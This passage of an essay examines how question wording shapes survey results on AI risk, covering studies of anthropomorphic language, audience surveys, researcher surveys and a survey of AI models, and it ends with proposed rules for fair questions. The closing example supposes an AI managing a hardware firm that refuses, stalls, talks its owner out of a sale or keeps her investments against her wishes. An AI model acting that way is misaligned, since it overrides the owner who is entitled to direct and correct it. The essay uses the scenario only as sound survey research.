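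Readers also objected that even the "slow" description included a lot of progress, such as AI that could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. One of the report's authors, speaking personally, replied that people only had to choose the closest description, so anyone who expected less progress could still choose "slow". But the label may have influenced what people considered normal. A year later, the programming example looks modest because models often finish longer tasks.

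### Human language and frightening content

People normally use the word "outsmart" about other people. Critics of such language argue that describing AI as if it were a person makes people misjudge what it can do. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 815 English-speaking Americans. Each answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Some read articles that described AI in human terms, such as how models "think and make the decisions they do". Others read versions in which Hou and colleagues had replaced such phrases with neutral ones, such as "the mechanisms behind them".

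The human terms made little or no difference to most answers. One set of questions concerned loss of control, such as whether people might become unable to turn off advanced AI. When Hou and colleagues combined articles about language models with articles about recommendation systems, which suggest things to buy or watch, the results favoured no effect on these answers. The results for language models alone were inconclusive.

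A separate group of 97 people read articles that warned of catastrophe. These articles worsened their opinion of AI's effect on society and lowered their confidence in safety testing, but had no clear effect on their opinions about loss of control. The questions about loss of control may not have been sensitive enough to detect a change, so the experiment is a weak test of whether describing AI in human terms affects those opinions. Hou and colleagues also studied only a single reading session, and years of headlines about scheming machines could have a larger effect. They did not vary the wording of the questions, so they did not test what happens when a survey replaces "outsmart" with a plainer phrase.

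A live argument did change opinions in March 2026, when Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared 89 people's answers from before his talk with their answers after the talk and discussion. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent.

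The change was smaller than it sounds. People chose among seven ranges, and the median moved up by one from the 40 to 60 per cent range. The average rose by only about 6 points, and 61 per cent of people chose the same range both times. Nine of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before raised their estimate, and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

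Since the question was the same both times, its wording can't explain the rise. The arguments may have persuaded people, or some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, though the survey was anonymous.

### Comparing one survey with another

The wording matters when comparing the Harvard audience with AI researchers. Before the talk, the audience's median was about 50 per cent, compared with the researchers' 5 per cent. Kestin and Soares took their question from the AI Impacts survey but added an instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". That instruction removes the possibility that governments step in, which may be a large part of why some researchers give low figures.

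Their list of ranges may also have raised the answers. Only one of the seven was below 5 per cent, so people who thought the chance was one in a million had to tick the same box as those who thought it was 4 per cent. The middle box was "roughly a coin flip", an easy choice for anyone unsure. The respondents had also chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they may already have been worried about AI. Nobody can tell from the two surveys how much of the gap each difference explains.

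Comparisons over time have the same problem. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35 per cent chose "somewhat slower" or "much slower". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. Opinion may well have shifted in three years of rapid progress, but the two figures can't show by how much, because the 2023 question concerned all AI and offered no option to stop.

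Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models the AI Impacts question that has no time limit. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and nine in ten answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Nine in ten of the 1,321 researchers answered between 0 and 70 per cent.

These 241 judgements are not independent, because the models learned from much the same text, which probably included reports of the AI Impacts survey. Of their explanations, 18 per cent referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. More expensive models gave somewhat higher figures, but Kauk does not treat this as proof that they understood the risk better.

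Kauk copied the question word for word, but the rest of the prompt was new. It described four possible causes of the catastrophe, with examples, and asked the model to choose the most likely one. The models received all of this before they gave a probability, so the list could have raised their answers if unpacking affects models as it affects people. Kauk used only one prompt and recommends varying the wording in future studies.

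### Whether the surveys are biased towards alarm

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objects that for some questions, respondents had to assume that somebody will build machines able to do every task, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubts that most respondents carefully analysed the risk. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complains that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

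Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. Her later FAQ gives further evidence that the sample was not biased. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Half of the researchers answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation, before the survey mentioned extinction. The median answer was still 5 per cent among people who had thought little or not at all about the effects of machines smarter than humans.

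The results are evidence against part of Dietterich's objection. The average was lowest when people were asked to assume such machines, and higher in the three versions without that assumption. Van Erven's complaint is fair, but naming a mechanism might well have made the answers more alarming, as it seems to have done for loss of control.

Dietterich's doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer. People who had hardly considered the subject gave a median of 5 per cent, so committed campaigners did not produce the result. But this also means that many respondents gave a figure without much thought, and wording probably influences such people most. Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and says that experts' predictions are inconsistent across wordings. She still thinks the forecasts matter, because they disprove the assumption that nobody who works on AI is worried, and because any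 policy on AI has to rest on some guess about the future.

She also warns against shortening the result to a "risk of extinction", because the questions also covered severe disempowerment and nobody knows how much of the 5 per cent refers to literal extinction. Many headlines about the survey shortened it this way.

### Rules for wording a fair question

These results suggest some rules for anyone who wants to ask whether a general AI, once given control of decisions, would inevitably outsmart us:

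1. Begin with an open question, such as what people expect to happen when firms let AI make decisions. Once they have read the word "outsmart", it is too late to learn whether they would have thought of it.
2. Describe what the AI can do and whom it is better than, instead of calling it "general". Small differences, such as "tasks" or "occupations", may bring very different machines to mind.
3. Turn "once given control" into a stated condition, and ask separately how likely that condition is.
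4. Define the outcome so that a stranger could check whether it had happened, and set a deadline.
5. Describe the outcomes on both sides in equal detail, so that unpacking does not favour one of them.
6. Let people give very small and very large chances, and leave out "inevitably". Anyone who believes it can answer 100 per cent.
7. Give different wordings to random groups and publish all the results.
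8. Report the answer in the words of the question.

For the hardware firm, the question might read like this. Suppose an AI that forecasts and bargains better than most shop managers sets the prices, hires the staff and invests the spare cash. The owner can withdraw its permissions at any time, and she has an accountant and a bank. During the first five years, she tells it to sell some investments that it would otherwise keep. What is the chance of each of these outcomes, given that the chances must add up to 100 per cent?

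- The AI sells the investments when she asks.
- The AI refuses or delays, but she gets them sold within a month.
- The AI talks her out of selling.
- The AI still has the investments after a month, although she wants to sell.

The AI gets its way in the last two outcomes, so someone who thinks it would win every such dispute should give the first two no chance. Someone who thinks only that it would win sooner or later could give the first two a high chance here, but a lower one if the question covered every dispute over fifty years.

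The answers would apply only to firms like this one, so asking about governments or armies would require different versions of the question. Another random group could answer the same question about a human manager. If both groups gave similar answers, the first group's fears would have less to do with AI than with letting anyone else run the firm.
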